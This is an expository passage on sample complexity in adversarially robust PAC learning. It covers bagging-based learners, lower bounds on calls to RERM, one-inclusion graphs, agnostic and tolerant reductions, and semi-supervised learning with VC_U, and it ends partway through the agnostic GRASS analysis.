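For some classes, the learner can replace the vote with a member of H that errs almost as rarely. Whether this is possible depends on the projection number of H, which is the smallest whole number p ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/p of the collection disagree with the majority.

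For thresholds on a line, p = 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is a threshold. For the class on which proper learners fail, p is infinite. In a large collection of distinct classifiers from one block, almost all output +1 at any given point in the block's perturbation sets, but no member of H outputs +1 at all of those points.

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that when p is finite, on the order of (pd log p + log(1/δ))/α examples are enough for a proper learner to succeed. In their proof, wherever the replacement classifier errs, at least a fraction 1/p of the voting classifiers err too. The counting argument still works with 1/p in place of one half, but gives a larger bound. The result improves on the best earlier bound for ordinary proper learning, which had p² instead of p.

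### Bootstrap bagging

Montasser reached the same sample size independently, and Hanneke and Shaeiri acknowledge that his result for the realizable setting came slightly earlier. His algorithm uses bootstrap samples, which draw from the data with replacement:

1. Choose t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and run RERM on them.
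3. Repeat these steps on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times, and output the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

The proof starts with a rule φ that moves each input x to one point of U(x). Under robust realizability, RERM returns a classifier that is correct at φ(x) for every training example, for any choice of φ. So if we replace each input with φ(x), RERM becomes an ordinary learner that makes no mistakes on its training sample. Training RERM on different samples from D can give different classifiers, and some fraction of them may be wrong at φ(x) for a new example. By ordinary VC theory, the expected square of this fraction is at most of order d/n.

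This holds for every φ, including the one that moves each x to the perturbation that the largest fraction of RERM's classifiers mislabel. That φ depends on D and RERM but not on any particular training sample, so VC theory still applies. Therefore, few examples have a perturbation that a large fraction of the classifiers get wrong. Every classifier can still have high robust error, as in the class on which proper learners fail, because the classifiers make errors at different points.

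The learner has only one sample from D, so Montasser applies the same result to the uniform distribution over its n examples. A bootstrap sample of n − 1 draws with replacement omits a given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. Suppose the vote trained without example i is wrong at some point of U(xᵢ). Then at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong at that point, and so are at least 18% of all the bootstrap classifiers. By the VC bound, this can happen for only on the order of d of the n examples.

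The binomial proof counts subsets, while the bootstrap proof uses a bound on the average squared error. Both papers are recent preprints, so it is somewhat reassuring that two different arguments reach the same conclusion. However, both proofs use the same 2023 step to get from expected error to high confidence.

### How many times the learner must call RERM

The dual VC dimension d* no longer affects the number of examples needed, but it still affects the amount of computation. A vote over randomly selected classifiers has to approximate the full vote at every point the adversary might use, and on the order of d* classifiers are enough. In ordinary PAC learning under realizability, by contrast, recent work that Montasser cites shows that a majority vote of three ERM classifiers is optimal.

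Montasser proves that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that know H only through the classifiers that RERM returns. For every VC dimension d and every sample size, he constructs a family of classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. If a learner given that many examples makes fewer than d* calls to RERM, then for some class in the family and some robustly realizable distribution, its robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

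Each class in the family contains many classifiers f₁, f₂, …. The adversary moves inputs to points (b, J), where b is the correct label and J is a set of at most 2^d − 1 indices. The classifier fᵢ outputs the wrong label if i is in J and the correct label otherwise. The majority vote of any d* distinct classifiers is correct at every such point, because J is too small to contain more than half of their indices.

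The case d = 1 shows that fewer classifiers may not be enough. Here J contains at most one index and d* = 3. Suppose the learner makes two calls and receives f₁ and f₂.

| Classifier | Output at (+1, {1}) | Output at (−1, {2}) |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| any other, including the robust one | +1 | −1 |

The two points need different labels, but f₁ and f₂ do not distinguish between them, and the learner does not see the descriptions (b, J). The inputs come in many blocks, each a copy of the same points in its own random order, and a test example almost always comes from a block that is not in the training data. The learner therefore has to guess which point is which, and it is wrong about half the time. A third classifier, f₃, would remove the need to guess, because the majority vote of f₁, f₂ and f₃ is correct at both points.

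For larger d, Montasser uses the same argument, dividing up to d* − 1 returned classifiers into two groups of at most 2^d − 1 and using one group as J at each point. The learner might still succeed if RERM returned the robust classifier itself, so he makes the class large enough that this is unlikely even after all the training examples. RERM's choice among equally good classifiers might also help the learner by revealing something about the order of the points, but he shows that a limited number of calls can reveal very little about a typical block.

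### The improvement over the 2019 bound

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, with on the order of

(d·d*/α) log(d·d*/α) + log(1/δ)/α

examples. Since d* can be close to 2^(d+1), this bound can be exponential in d. Their learner also outputs a vote, but the proof has to account for the data that determine it:

1. Run RERM on every subset of about d training examples.
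2. Use boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to points that earlier classifiers got wrong, to select a sequence of these classifiers. At every point of every training perturbation set, at least 5/9 of the sequence is correct.
3. Choose about d* classifiers from the sequence whose majority is still correct at all these points.
4. The resulting vote depends on only about d·d* of the training examples. A classifier that a few examples determine, and that makes no robust errors on the whole sample, is unlikely to have high robust error on new data.

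The last step is a sample compression argument. Its bound grows with the total number of examples needed to reconstruct all the classifiers in the vote, which is why it contains the product d·d*. In the bagging proofs, adding classifiers to the vote requires more computation but no more data.

The table compares the two figures for d = 10 and α = 0.01, ignoring constant factors and the confidence term.

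| Bound | d* = 10 | d* = 2,047, the largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 92,000 examples | about 30 million examples |
| 2026 | 1,000 examples | 1,000 examples |

These figures are not realistic sample sizes, because the constants matter. For d = 10, the explicit bound of 60d/(n + 1) on the expected robust error of binomial bagging falls to 1% only at about 60,000 examples.

The saving in computation is even larger. The 2019 algorithm calls RERM about n^d times, which is 10³⁰ for n = 1,000 and d = 10, whereas Montasser's algorithm needs on the order of 2,000 calls even for the largest possible d*. Montasser and colleagues had asked in 2019 whether a bound linear in d was possible and suggested bagging as one kind of improper learner to consider.

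Bagging also reduces the number of examples needed for some easier versions of the problem. For finite perturbation sets, it removes the factor log K. In tolerant learning, the comparison radius is larger than the adversary's by a fraction γ. The best earlier bound that Montasser cites for this setting contains a term of order k log(1 + 1/γ), where k is the number of input coordinates. This term is about 1,400 for MNIST images with γ = 0.2. The new bound applies without any tolerance and depends on k only through d.

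### Why robust learning can still need more data

Hanneke and Shaeiri say their result shows that, in the distribution-free setting, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. An earlier result appears to contradict this. According to Montasser and colleagues, Schmidt and others showed in 2018 that for certain mixtures of two Gaussians in k dimensions, a constant number of examples suffices for ordinary learning, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √k/log k.

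A calculation with halfspaces shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose k = 10,000 and the two labels are equally likely. The positive inputs are centred on a vector of +1s and −1s that the learner doesn't know, and the negative inputs are centred on the opposite vector. Each coordinate also has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5. The learner uses the average of yx over its examples as the weights w of a halfspace. The adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.5.

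| Examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | above 99.9% |
| 4 | below 0.01% | about 71% |
| 9 | below 0.01% | about 1% |
| 25 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm to ordinary accuracy, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new input and mostly cancels in the sum w·x. But the adversary can shift the sum by 0.5 times the total absolute weight, which is large when the weights are noisy. Averaging more examples reduces both the noise and the adversary's influence. The table describes only this learner, while the lower bound by Schmidt and others applies to every learner.

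The two results are compatible because one covers the hardest distributions and the other covers a particular distribution. Halfspaces through the origin in 10,000 dimensions have VC dimension 10,000, so the distribution-free figure for α = 0.01 is about a million examples, with or without an adversary. The Gaussians above are far easier for both tasks, but less so with an adversary. Robust learning can therefore need many times more data than ordinary learning on a particular distribution while both remain below the same worst-case figure.

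Gaussian classes also violate robust realizability, but this does not explain the difference, because the worst-case figures match in the agnostic setting too. Despite the theorem, a robust image classifier may still need more photographs than an ordinary one. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that researchers who use adversarial training observe large gaps between robust accuracy on training and test data, and they leave open whether bagging adversarially trained models would narrow these gaps.

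### What a particular class and perturbation set require

The figure d/α is a worst case over perturbation sets as well as distributions, so a learner may need far fewer examples for a particular pair of H and U. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) give the example of halfspaces in infinitely many dimensions, where the adversary can change all but the first k coordinates arbitrarily. The VC dimension is infinite, but a robust classifier must ignore the coordinates that the adversary can change. A learner can therefore discard them and needs on the order of k examples for a fixed target error.

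One way to find how many examples a given pair requires is to represent the learning problem as a graph, called the global one-inclusion graph. Each vertex is a dataset of n examples on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors. An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples and whose remaining examples have different labels but overlapping perturbation sets.

For thresholds on a line with ε = 0.15, suppose one dataset consists of 0.2 and 0.38, both labelled −1, and another consists of 0.2 labelled −1 and 0.62 labelled +1. Some threshold is robust on each dataset, and the adversary can move both 0.38 and 0.62 to 0.5, so an edge joins the two datasets. A learner that has seen only the example at 0.2 and now receives the input 0.5 cannot tell which dataset it came from, so any label it outputs is wrong for one of them.

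Choosing a label means directing the edge towards the dataset for which that label is correct. For each dataset, count the examples that have at least one edge directed away from the dataset. If this count is at most c for every dataset, the corresponding learner has an expected robust error of at most c/n after n − 1 examples. With 2n − 1 examples, the learner that minimizes the largest count has a worst-case expected error at most four times that of any other learner with n examples.

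The graph also yields a dimension s, the largest n for which, in some finite part of the graph, every way of directing the edges gives at least one dataset a count of n/3 or more. Montasser and colleagues prove that H is robustly learnable with respect to U exactly when s is finite. Under robust realizability, the number of examples needed is at least of order s/α and at most of order (s/α) log²(s/α), plus a confidence term.

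If the adversary can replace any input with any other, s is at most 1. All examples in a robustly labelled dataset then have the same label, so the graph has no edges for n > 1.

The best learner for a particular pair may need to know the perturbation sets of inputs outside its sample. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it uses only the perturbation sets of its training inputs. Adversarial training and the 2019 algorithm are local, and so are both kinds of bagging, because RERM looks only at training inputs. They construct a problem that no local learner can solve:

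1. The inputs form columns, each with a top, a middle and a bottom point. Every classifier in H outputs +1 at the top points and −1 at the bottom points, and H contains every possible labelling of the middle points.
2. The data consist of top points labelled +1 and bottom points labelled −1.
3. In each column, the adversary can move either the top point or the bottom point to the middle, but not both. A coin flip for each column decides which.

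A learner that knows U can label every middle point correctly without any data, but a local learner finds the right label only in columns that its sample includes. If the data cover 3n columns and the learner has n examples, its sample misses at least two thirds of the columns. In a missed column, it mislabels the middle point half of the time, and the adversary can use that error on only one of the column's two inputs. The expected robust error is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. This does not contradict the guarantees for bagging, since H has infinite VC dimension here.

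The dimension s is hard to calculate because its definition involves every way of directing the edges. Montasser and colleagues made three conjectures about it in 2022. One was that s is at most a constant times d for every perturbation set, and Montasser's analysis of bagging proves this.

Another conjecture is that a simpler dimension, which does not involve directing edges, determines the number of examples needed for every pair of H and U. This dimension is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has an edge at each of the n examples in every dataset. It equals the VC dimension when the adversary cannot change inputs. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed this conjecture as an open problem in September 2026. The remaining conjecture is that the robust shattering dimension, which gives a lower bound on the number of examples, can stay bounded while s grows without limit. If so, the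 robust shattering dimension does not determine which classes are robustly learnable.

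## What changes when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust

The bagging guarantees in the realizable setting rely on RERM making no robust errors on any part of the sample. That condition fails when labels are noisy or when perturbation sets with different labels overlap. In the agnostic setting, the learner must instead reach robust error at most R\* + α, where R\* is the lowest robust error in H. Theorists often solve the realizable case first because general reductions turn a realizable learner into an agnostic one.

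Ordinary PAC learning does not need such a reduction. When the VC dimension is finite, observed error rates approach their true values for all classifiers in H at once, which is enough for learning in both settings. Observed robust error rates may not converge this way even when d = 1, as in the construction with 2,000 inputs.

Hopkins, Kane and colleagues observe in *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2023) that almost every reasonable variant of PAC learning has some version of this equivalence, but that earlier proofs relied on special features of each variant. They also prove that the equivalence can fail when labels are real numbers. A label can then encode which classifier produced it, so a single clean example identifies the classifier, but a little noise destroys the encoding. For robust learning with two labels, the equivalence holds and has two quite different proofs.

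### Boosting on the robustly realizable part of the sample

Montasser and colleagues adapted a reduction that David, Moran and Yehudayoff published in 2016 for ordinary learning. Let m₀ be the number of examples that a realizable learner needs to reach robust error at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. Given n examples from any distribution, the reduction works as follows:

1. Run RERM on the whole sample and discard the examples on which its classifier makes robust errors. The remaining examples, S′, are the largest part of the sample on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors.
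2. Give the examples in S′ equal weight. Robust realizability holds for every weighting of S′, so for some choice of m₀ examples from S′, the realizable learner outputs a classifier with weighted robust error at most 1/3.
3. Multiply the weight of each example on which this classifier is robust by about 0.78, rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and find a new classifier as in step 2. Continue for 1 + 48 ln |S′| rounds.
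4. Output the majority vote of all the classifiers.

Suppose S′ has 1,000 examples and the first classifier is robust on 700 of them. After reweighting, the other 300 have 35.5% of the weight. The second classifier may make robust errors on at most a third of the weight, so it must be robust on some of those 300. With 1,000 examples, the reweighting and training continue for about 333 rounds.

At the end, for each example in S′, more than half of the classifiers are correct on the whole perturbation set, so their majority vote is too. The vote can therefore make robust errors only on the discarded examples, which means it makes no more robust errors on the sample than the best classifier in H.

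The vote must also do well on new data. Each round uses m₀ examples, so a list of m₀(1 + 48 ln n) examples is enough to reconstruct the vote. A sample compression argument then shows that its robust error on new data is close to its robust error on the sample. The reduction needs on the order of

(m₀/α²) log²(m₀/α) + log(1/δ)/α²

examples. Ordinary agnostic learning also has the factor 1/α², so the price of the reduction is the squared logarithm. One logarithm comes from the number of boosting rounds and the other from the number of ways to choose the examples that determine the vote.

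Any improvement in the realizable setting carries over to this one through m₀, which could be exponential in d with the 2019 learner but is proportional to d with bagging. Montasser combines bagging with this reduction and obtains robust error at most R\* plus a term of order √((d log² n + log(1/δ))/n), using on the order of d\*(log n + log(1/δ)) calls to RERM. The constants are large. For m₀ = 10, the explicit bound in the 2019 proof guarantees robust error within 0.1 of R\* only with about 62 million examples or more.

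The reduction can also make the computation harder. Under robust realizability, RERM has to find a classifier with no robust errors, while step 1 requires one with as few robust errors as possible. Hopkins and colleagues note that even in ordinary learning, halfspaces are easy to learn in the realizable setting but NP-hard to learn properly in the agnostic setting.

### Trying every labelling

The reduction by Hopkins and colleagues does not use boosting or sample compression. For ordinary learning it has three steps:

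1. Draw a sample of unlabelled inputs.
2. Run the realizable learner on every labelling of these inputs that H can produce, and keep all the resulting classifiers.
3. Draw a labelled sample and output the classifier from this list that makes the fewest errors on it.

One of the labellings in step 2 comes from the best classifier in H, h\*. The realizable learner's guarantee applies to this labelling, so with high probability the learner's output on it is close to h\*. The labelled sample is needed only to choose a good classifier from a finite list. For thresholds on a line with 20 different inputs, the list has at most 21 classifiers.

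With an adversary, the labels that h\* gives may not be robustly realizable. In the example with two intervals and ε = 0.15, the threshold 0.5 has the lowest possible robust error, 12.5%. But an adversary can change its prediction on every input between 0.35 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.65, so the realizable learner's guarantee does not cover a sample that contains these inputs.

Hopkins and colleagues therefore run the learner on every subset of the unlabelled inputs, as well as on every labelling. One subset contains exactly the inputs around which h\* outputs a single label. The learner cannot do worse than h\* on the omitted inputs, because h\* makes a robust error on them whatever their true labels. In the example, the omitted inputs account for the entire 12.5%.

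The subsets make the list much longer. If the realizable learner needs d/α examples, the reduction needs about d/α unlabelled inputs, and the number of subsets is exponential in the number of inputs. Choosing from the list then takes about d/α³ labelled examples, ignoring constants and the confidence term. For d = 10 and α = 0.1, that is 10,000 examples, compared with 1,000 at the ordinary agnostic rate of d/α². As with binomial bagging, running the learner on every subset is impossible in practice.

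In return, the reduction works when the learner relies on knowledge about the inputs, such as which family their distribution belongs to. Robust learning then also requires the realizable learner to succeed on what Hopkins and colleagues call the robust closure of the family. This closure contains the original distributions and, for every distribution in the family and every h in H, the same distribution restricted to inputs around which h outputs a single label.

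For example, suppose the inputs follow the standard normal distribution, H contains all thresholds at finite t, and ε = 0.5. Every threshold then has positive robust error, so a guarantee that covers only robustly realizable problems with normal inputs applies to no problem. The closure adds, for each t, the normal distribution with the inputs within 0.5 of t removed. The threshold at t is perfectly robust on this distribution if it also labels the inputs correctly, so a guarantee that covers the added distributions does apply to some problems. If the realizable guarantee already covers every distribution, the closure adds no new ones.

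### A bound that improves as the best robust error falls

Both reductions give guarantees that are weaker than necessary when R\* is small. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this by analysing binomial bagging directly in the agnostic setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error of their learner is at most

R\* + C(√(R\*B) + B), where B = (d + log(1/δ))/n.

C is an unspecified universal constant. When R\* = 0, the square root is zero and the bound is CB, which falls in proportion to 1/n. When R\* is well above B, the square root dominates and the excess over R\* falls in proportion to 1/√n. The two terms are equal at R\* = B, so a class whose best classifier is only slightly short of perfect robustness gets almost the realizable guarantee.

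The table gives the excess over R\* as a multiple of C. The last column shows how much the excess falls when the learner has 100 times as many examples.

| R\* | B = 0.001 | B = 0.00001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.00011 | 18 times |
| 0.05 | 0.0081 | 0.00072 | 11 times |
| 0.3 | 0.0183 | 0.00174 | 11 times |

At B = 0.001, the excess is about eight times as large when the best robust error is 5% as when it is zero. Setting d = 10 and n = 10,000 also gives B = 0.001 if we ignore the confidence term. With those values, the excess in Montasser's agnostic bound is about 0.29 times that bound's constant, even when R\* = 0.

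For d = 100 and α = 0.01, the background section gave classical sample sizes of 10,000 under realizability and 1,000,000 in the agnostic setting. With R\* = 0.05, the new bound is about 69,000 examples, again ignoring constants and the confidence term. No learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in general, because it matches known lower bounds for ordinary learning.

**Where the square root comes from.** As in the realizable proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri test classifiers on examples left out of their training. Let pᵢ be the largest fraction of the classifiers trained without the i-th example that are wrong at a single point of U(xᵢ), and let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any classifier in H makes on the sample.

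RERM is always correct on the examples it keeps in the realizable setting, but it can make errors on them when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. On any subset, its classifier makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the full sample makes there, and on average half of that classifier's r errors fall in the subset. VC theory limits how much more often the classifiers err on omitted examples than on kept ones. So the sum of the pᵢ is at most r plus a term of order √(dn).

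Dividing by n turns the extra term into √(d/n), which is too large when R\* is near zero. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore subtract a small number τ from each pᵢ and drop the examples where the result is zero or negative. If m examples remain, the extra term is at most c√(dm) − τm for some constant c, which is at most c²d/(4τ) for any sample size.

Other steps of the proof make up for the subtraction by multiplying R\* by about 1 + τ. Up to constants, the total excess is then τR\* + B/τ. Choosing τ to balance the two terms gives √(R\*B), except when R\* is so small that τ reaches its upper limit of 1/8 and the excess is of order B. Since τ appears only in the proof, the learner does not need the values of R\* or d.

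**Why the learner does not use a simple majority.** A majority vote can err on example i once pᵢ reaches 1/2, so the number of errors may be as large as twice the sum of the pᵢ. Under realizability, this factor of two only doubles a quantity of order d/n. If R\* = 5%, the same factor could weaken the guarantee to 10%.

The learner instead gives each point a score, the fraction of classifiers that output +1 there, and outputs +1 where the score reaches a cut-off. It computes the scores from the first two thirds of the sample, averaging over training sets of different sizes, and uses the last third to choose the cut-off with the fewest robust errors. A cut-off drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would produce a robust error on example i with probability pᵢ. The average number of errors over all cut-offs is therefore the sum of the pᵢ, without the factor of 2, and at least one cut-off makes no more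 errors than this average.

### When the best robust error is high

More data reduces only the excess error above R\*. If the best classifier in H has a robust error of 30%, the upper bound on the learner's robust error stays at or above 30% for any sample size. An improper learner may do better than every member of H, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Whether a different hypothesis class could lower the 30% depends on its cause. For the two Gaussian classes described earlier, the lowest robust error of any classifier at ε = 1.5 is 30.9%, so changing H cannot help. In Nakkiran's first construction, every classifier of the form sign(w·x) has a robust error of at least 32%, while a vote over rounded coordinates has almost none. A larger class that contained the rounded vote would bring R\* close to zero, but it would also increase d if its VC dimension is higher. The agnostic bound does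 not distinguish between the two cases, since it depends on the distribution only through R\*.

### Competing at a larger radius

Tolerant learning instead compares the learner's error with the best robust error in H at radius (1 + γ)ε, for some γ > 0. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit it to Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023).

Tolerance makes the learner's goal easier, because no classifier has a lower robust error at the larger radius than at the smaller one. But it also makes the realizability assumption stronger, so a theorem about tolerant learning in the realizable setting covers fewer distributions than one without tolerance. Earlier examples show how much the comparison can change for γ = 0.5.

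| Distribution and class | ε | Best robust error at ε | Best robust error at 1.5ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two intervals, thresholds | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Two intervals, thresholds | 0.08 | 0 | 5% |
| Two Gaussians, halfspaces | 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |

In the second row, robust realizability holds at the adversary's radius, but a tolerant learner meets its goal with a robust error of 5%. In the third row, the tolerant guarantee starts at nearly twice the best halfspace's robust error against the actual adversary.

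Tolerance was attractive because it allowed much smaller sample sizes than the 2019 bound. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, Ashtiani and colleagues proved in 2023 that a sample size essentially linear in d is enough. For their agnostic learner, which uses sample compression, the sample size also depends on the doubling dimension of the input space. The doubling dimension measures how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball, and it is proportional to k in k-dimensional space.

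Bhattacharjee and others (2023) showed that a tolerant variant of RERM works for bounded perturbation sets in k-dimensional space, under additional geometric conditions. In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues obtained an essentially linear dependence on d without further assumptions about H. Their learners are simple and "almost proper", meaning the output is similar to a member of H but need not belong to it.

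The k log(1 + 1/γ) term in the 2025 paper's tolerant bound grows without limit as γ approaches zero. Covering a ball of radius (1 + γ)ε with balls of radius γε takes at least (1 + 1/γ)^k of them, and the term is the logarithm of that number. For MNIST images, where k = 784, setting γ = 0.2 means at least 6⁷⁸⁴ balls.

The 2026 bounds, which have no such term, also apply to tolerant learning, because a learner whose robust error at radius ε is within α of the best at that radius is also at most α above the best robust error at any larger radius. Tolerance is therefore no longer needed for a sample size linear in d, but it may still allow simpler learners, or ones whose output is closer to H.

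The result mentioned earlier, that proper learners can fail even with tolerance, also comes from the 2025 paper. We can see why by slightly changing the class that defeats proper learners without tolerance. If the inputs are more than 2(1 + γ)ε apart and each classifier's private −1 points stay within ε of the inputs it selects, then the classifier that selects only inputs that never occur is also robust at the larger radius. But every member of H still makes robust errors at radius ε on a third of all the inputs, and a proper learner still has to guess which unseen inputs can occur.

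## How the assumption can reduce the need for labels

Robust realizability rules out many distributions on which the hypothesis class H would be hard to learn. A learner may therefore need fewer labelled examples to reach low ordinary error, even if it will never face an adversary. When unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain, the same reduction can carry over to robust learning.

### Labelling whole perturbation sets

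The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues introduced a stricter count, which Attias and colleagues call VC_U. It is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way while giving each input's whole perturbation set a single label. VC_U is never larger than d, and the two are equal when the adversary cannot change the input.

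For example, suppose there are 100 inputs and the adversary can move each of them to the same point c. Let H contain every labelling of these 101 points, so d = 101. A classifier can give one perturbation set either label, but it cannot give two sets different labels because both contain c, so VC_U = 1. Here, robust realizability means that all inputs that occur have the same label, so one labelled example is enough. Without the assumption, the labels could be arbitrary, and the learner would have to see most of the inputs.

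The robust shattering dimension, RS_U, counts points that the adversary can reach from two directions. It is the largest m for which there are points t₁, …, tₘ with these properties:

- Each tᵢ lies in the perturbation sets of two inputs, aᵢ and bᵢ, which may be the same input.
- For every pattern of labels, one classifier in H labels all of U(aᵢ) as +1 wherever the pattern has +1 for tᵢ, and all of U(bᵢ) as −1 wherever it has −1.

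RS_U lies between VC_U and d. Montasser and colleagues proved that robust learning needs at least on the order of RS_U/α examples under robust realizability.

A one-dimensional version of their construction shows that VC_U can be much smaller than RS_U. Let ε = 1, and place an input a at 0 and an input b at 2. Their perturbation sets, [−1, 1] and [1, 3], share only the point 1. Every classifier outputs +1 on the rest of U(a) and −1 on the rest of U(b), but it may give the shared point either label. Now take 100 such pairs, far apart, and let H contain every combination of labels for the shared points. Then RS_U = d = 100. But VC_U = 0, because a classifier can be constant on U(a) only if it outputs +1 there, and constant on U(b) only if it outputs −1 there.

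### Ordinary accuracy from fewer labels

Attias and colleagues prove that, under robust realizability, a learner can reach ordinary error α from on the order of

(VC_U/α) log²(VC_U/α) + log(1/δ)/α

labelled examples. The VC dimension does not appear, so the bound holds even when d is infinite. Up to the logarithmic factor it is the best possible. If H can label VC_U whole perturbation sets in every way, then every labelling of the inputs at their centres is robustly realizable, and the learner has to find the right one just as in ordinary learning.

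The proof replaces each classifier h with a partial version. At an input x, the partial version outputs h(x) if h gives the same label to every point of U(x), and ⋆ otherwise. A ⋆ always counts as an error, even if h(x) is correct. With ε = 0.08, for instance, the partial version of the threshold 0.5 outputs −1 below 0.42, ⋆ from 0.42 up to but not including 0.58, and +1 from 0.58 on.

The ordinary error of the partial version equals the robust error of h. Robust realizability therefore becomes standard realizability for the class of partial classifiers. Only patterns without ⋆ count toward the VC dimension of that class, so it equals VC_U. Attias and colleagues then apply a 2021 theorem by Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran that every partial class of finite VC dimension is learnable.

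However, a classifier that fits the sample can still have high error. Suppose a learner has seen 50 of the 100 inputs that share the point c, all labelled +1. RERM may return a classifier that outputs +1 on those inputs and on c, but −1 on the other 50. This classifier makes no robust errors on the sample, but it is wrong on half of the data if all inputs are equally likely.

For some classes, every proper learner fails in this way. Attias and colleagues adapt the earlier construction with 3n inputs, of which only 2n occur, so that all the perturbation sets share a point c. Each classifier in H then gives exactly n inputs a different label from the one it gives c, so it mislabels at least n of the unperturbed inputs. A proper learner again has to guess which unseen inputs occur, so even ordinary accuracy requires an improper learner here.

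The improper learner uses a simpler version of the global one-inclusion graph. Given n − 1 training inputs and one new input, the vertices are the labellings without ⋆ that some partial classifier produces on these n inputs, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one input. The learner directs the edges as before. If two labellings agree with all the training labels, the learner predicts the new label from the direction of the edge between them. If only one agrees, the learner predicts the label it gives the new input.

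The expected error is at most of order VC_U/n, and boosting turns this into a bound that holds with high probability. For distinct inputs that share c, the only labellings in the graph are all +1 and all −1, so the new input gets the same label as the others. The bad classifier that RERM might return doesn't affect this prediction, because its partial version outputs ⋆ on the new input.

### Halfspaces with a margin

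For halfspaces, robust realizability is the margin condition, and a margin can bound VC_U regardless of the number of coordinates k. Suppose inputs have length at most 1, the adversary uses ℓ2 balls of radius ε, and H contains the halfspaces through the origin. If H can label m whole balls in every way, then for every pattern of labels some w of length 1 satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > ε for all m inputs. Adding these inequalities shows that the vector y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ is longer than mε for every pattern. But its squared length, averaged over all patterns, is at most m. Hence m²ε² < m, so VC_U is below 1/ε².

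When ε = 0.1 and k = 10,000, d is 10,000 but VC_U is at most 99. For α = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labels falls from a million to about 10,000. Montasser and colleagues note that for linear predictors and Euclidean balls, VC_U equals the fat-shattering dimension, an older measure of learning with a margin. An improper learner is unnecessary for halfspaces, because the classical perceptron algorithm outputs a halfspace and makes at most 1/ε² mistakes on such data.

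The margin reduces the number of examples needed by much less when the learner must be robust. Let u be a direction and let t₁, …, t₉₉₉₉ be points perpendicular to u and to one another. The adversary can move both tᵢ + εu and tᵢ − εu to tᵢ. For any pattern of labels, some halfspace with w tilted slightly from u is robust on tᵢ + εu wherever the label is +1 and on tᵢ − εu wherever it is −1. RS_U is therefore at least 9,999, and a robust learner needs on the order of 10,000/α examples in the worst case, though not all of them need labels.

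### Robust learning from mostly unlabelled data

If the learner knows exactly which inputs can occur, it can discard every classifier in H that is not constant on the perturbation sets of those inputs. The robust classifier is kept, and for every remaining classifier, ordinary error equals robust error. On the inputs that occur, the remaining class has VC dimension at most VC_U, so an ordinary proper learner succeeds with about VC_U/α labels.

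In practice the learner has only a finite sample of unlabelled inputs. Attias and colleagues' algorithm for this case, GRASS, works as follows:

1. Use the labelled examples and the partial classifiers to learn a classifier h₁ with ordinary error at most α/3.
2. Label a large unlabelled sample with h₁.
3. Run an agnostic robust learner on this sample, and output its classifier h₂.

The classifier h₁ may be far from robust, but its labels are wrong at most α/3 of the time. On the relabelled data, the perfectly robust classifier in H makes robust errors only where h₁ is wrong, so its robust error is at most α/3. The agnostic learner adds at most α/3, so h₂ has robust error of at most 2α/3 with respect to the labels from h₁. Switching back to the true labels adds at most another α/3, for a total of at most α. The learner that produces h₂ must be agnostic because the mistakes of h₁ act as label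 noise.

The algorithm needs about VC_U/α labelled examples, and about as many unlabelled inputs as a fully supervised learner needs labelled ones. Every learner needs at least on the order of VC_U/α labels, however many unlabelled inputs it has. A learner that doesn't know the input distribution also needs at least on the order of RS_U/α inputs in total. For the halfspaces above with α = 0.01, the algorithm needs about 10,000 labels and a million unlabelled inputs, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

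The 100 touching pairs are an extreme case. Under robust realizability, a always has the label +1 and b always has −1, so the learner gains nothing from labels. It needs to know which input in each pair occurs, since both cannot occur, and it can learn this from unlabelled data. Ordinary PAC learning has no comparable gap, because VC_U, RS_U and d are all equal there.

Unlabelled data do not fix the failure of proper learners under adversarial attack. In the class where these learners fail, every label is +1, so an unlabelled input is as informative as a labelled one.

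The 2026 sample bounds reduce the number of unlabelled inputs needed for the last step of GRASS. With the 2019 robust learner, the algorithm needed on the order of d·d\*/α inputs, up to logarithmic factors. The best robust error on the relabelled data is at most α/3, and for errors that small, the agnostic bound by Hanneke and Shaeiri shows that on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/α inputs are enough.

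The new bounds also make one variant of GRASS less useful. In this variant, suggested by Attias and colleagues, an ordinary learner for H replaces the partial classifiers in the first step and needs about d/α labels. In 2022 that was an exponential improvement on the best fully supervised bound. Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri have since proved that d/α labels suffice for fully supervised robust learning, so GRASS now saves labels only when VC_U is well below d.

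### When no classifier in H is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, GRASS with on the order of VC_U/α² labels, up to logarithmic factors, guarantees robust error of at most 3R\* + α, where R\* is again the lowest robust error in H. If R\* = 5%, the guarantee is 15% + α. The factor of 3 comes from the same calculation as before:

- The first classifier, h₁, has ordinary error of at most R\* + α/3.
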